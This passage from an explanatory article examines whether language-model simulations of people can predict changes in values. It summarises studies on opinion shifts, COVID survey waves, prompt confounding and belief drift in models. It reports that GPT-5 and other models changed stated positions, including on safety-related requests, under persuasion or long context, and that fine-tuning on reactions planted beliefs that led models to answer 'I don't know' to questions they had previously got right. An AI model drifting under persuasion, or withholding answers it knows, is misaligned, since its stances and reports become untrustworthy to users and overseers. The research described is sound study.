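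Some models also responded to details that did not significantly affect how real people changed. Half the participants saw each statement in its opposite form, for example "There should be no Universal Basic Income". Gemini's simulated people became less favourable to a basic income by 0.54 points on average when the statement supported it, but by only 0.05 when the statement opposed it. Real people moved by similar amounts with either wording, 0.43 and 0.36 respectively.

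The study has no group that answered twice without reading comments, so some of the changes may be the inconsistency people show when they answer the same question twice. The comments were also already on the internet, perhaps with other users' reactions, so the models may have been trained on them. Pohl and colleagues point out that this would make the models look better than they are.

### Starting from the wrong place

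Pohl and colleagues also had the models predict each person's starting opinion from the rest of the profile, and then predict the change from that predicted opinion. All six models failed at both steps. They predicted too few strong starting opinions, and the average of their second answers now also differed significantly from people's.

Our prospective mother's twin would start with an advantage here because her record contains her real rating of ambition, but the advantage would last only one step. A digital life model uses her simulated rating at the end of the first year as the starting point for the second, and so on for five years, with no real answers to correct it. Pohl and colleagues call this danger simulation drift. They predicted only one step at a time, so they didn't measure how fast the errors grow, but their results give a reason to expect each simulated year to be less reliable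 than the one before.

The models tend to change people's values a little at every step, which could add to the problem. This would make it hard to reproduce a mother who keeps the same values for four years and then changes sharply after one event.

### Sixteen waves of a pandemic

Zhang and Ma used a survey that questioned Americans throughout the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed people's lives far more than a Reddit comment does. The survey ran in 16 waves from April 2020 to January 2021, and its core sample was 1,177 people who had completed at least eight of them. For each wave, Zhang and Ma built twins from the participants' demographic details and their answers to some of that wave's questions, then had language models predict their answers to the rest.

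The four models Zhang and Ma compared were mostly between 75% and 80% accurate for August 2020. Zhang and Ma then varied the information about time in the prompt. Some prompts gave the correct date, a false date, or no date. Some described the state of the pandemic that month, including unemployment and local restrictions. Others replaced COVID-19 with an invented disease, the "BEIGUO pandemic".

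These changes hardly affected the results. Accuracy varied by no more than half a percentage point for three of the models, and by 1.3 points for the fourth, which did worse with false dates and the invented disease. Giving one model the correct dates and background for all 16 waves did not consistently improve its accuracy either. The models could usually answer questions about the date and the event, which shows that they had processed the information.

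Zhang and Ma conclude that the models recognise historical context but give it little weight when predicting what a particular person will say. A less damaging explanation is that the date may have added nothing, because the twins already had the person's answers from the same wave. If someone has just reported that she is afraid of catching the virus and has lost her job, those answers already contain most of the relevant information about August 2020.

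On either explanation, the study does not test whether the twins can predict the average shift or the personal shift, because each twin received fresh answers at every wave and predicted other answers from the same wave. To test that, the study would have had to give the twins the April answers and have them predict the August ones.

Hindsight would complicate even that test. A current model was trained on years of writing about how the pandemic unfolded, while the people answering in August 2020 didn't know whether a vaccine would work. Zhang and Ma suggest that a date in the prompt may elicit what people wrote later rather than the uncertainty they felt then. A model asked about the woman's first year as a mother could have the same problem, because many parents describe that year long after it is over.

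None of these studies followed people through a birth, a divorce or a change of career. Household panels such as the German one could supply the data for a test.

### Changing one fact in a prompt

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), as Zhang and Ma summarise it, George Gui and Olivier Toubia argue that changing one attribute in a prompt can also change things the prompt doesn't mention. If a persona becomes 65 years old, for example, the model may also treat the person as retired, less healthy and on a different income, because those facts tend to appear together in its training text. So if a researcher adds "has a five-year-old daughter" to the woman's description and compares the answers before and after, the difference may not be the effect of motherhood alone.

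In a real experiment, random assignment prevents this. The people who receive a message and those who don't are alike on average in age, income and everything else, so the message is the only systematic difference between them. In the simulated comparison, the unmentioned facts may differ as well:

simulated change = change due to the child + change due to everything else the model now assumes

Suppose the woman's simulated ambition falls from 8 to 5 when a five-year-old child is added to her description. The model may also have simulated her as older, married and working part-time. If those differences account for 2 of the 3 points, the simulated effect of the child is three times too large, and the researcher can't detect the error from the total alone.

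A detailed record reduces the problem. If the prompt states that the woman is 34, unmarried and a full-time engineer, the simulation is less likely to depart from those facts. But the record can't remove the problem for a prediction about the future, because having a child really would change some of them. If the researcher fixes her job as full-time, the simulation can't show that she would go part-time and come to care less about promotion, but if the researcher leaves it open, the model will fill in whatever is typical of mothers. To separate the effects of having a child from what is merely typical of mothers, someone has to know in advance which changes in her life the child would cause, which is part of what she wants to find out.

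The same objection applies to both the average shift and the personal shift. The model may be estimating the average shift by comparing typical mothers with typical childless women, two groups that already differed before any of the women had children. When it predicts one woman's shift, it replaces details particular to her with assumed facts.

### When the model changes instead of the person

A simulated change can also come from the language model itself. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded models' positions on a set of questions, had them hold long conversations or read long texts, and then repeated the questions. The models were not simulating anyone. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in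 24.9%. When another model used persuasion techniques, GPT-5 changed its position in up to 72.7% of cases.

Geng and colleagues found that models changed some of their political answers just from reading, without anyone trying to persuade them. After reading up to 80,000 words of political writing, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of 51 political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. Longer extracts from conservative texts generally led to more changes, while with progressive texts the changes tended to come early or not at all.

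A generative agent in a five-year simulation might store hundreds of memories about sleepless nights, nursery fees and arguments over whose turn it is to cook, most of them written by the model. If the agent's rating of ambition then falls from 8 to 5, the model may have predicted how this woman would respond to those events, or it may have drifted towards the attitudes in the text in its context. The final rating would look the same either way. Geng and colleagues didn't use personas, so the drift could be weaker when a model is instructed to stay in character. Developers could check whether the rating still falls when they run the same agent through an equally long but uneventful simulation.

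Fine-tuning carries a related risk. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. All the reactions in a training set reflected one belief about the self, such as that the speaker is incapable, but rarely stated it. The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each of six beliefs.

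Before training, the models chose the reply matching any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training, they chose the reply matching the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time on parts of the questionnaire about subjects the training had not covered, such as how the speaker copes with problems or explains events. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable also answered "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously got right, about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

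This is partly encouraging for someone building a twin, because a model trained on the woman's diary might learn the outlook behind her reactions as well as her phrases, and predicting how she would react to an unfamiliar situation requires knowing that outlook. But Wu and colleagues wrote each training set to express a single belief, and real people are less consistent. When they gave a short version of the questionnaire to 515 adults, the negative replies each person chose largely expressed a mixture of beliefs. Someone who chose a reply expressing worthlessness in one kind of situation was barely more likely to choose worthlessness again than to choose some other negative belief.

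When models were trained on one character's reactions, the new belief also changed their judgements about other people, including one who never appeared in the training. Suppose the woman keeps a diary through a difficult first month with a baby and repeatedly writes that she can't cope. A twin trained on it could give more pessimistic answers about her career, her partner's abilities and her friends' marriages, and might decline questions that the old twin could answer. Someone comparing the twins from before and after the birth could easily mistake all of this for a change in her values.
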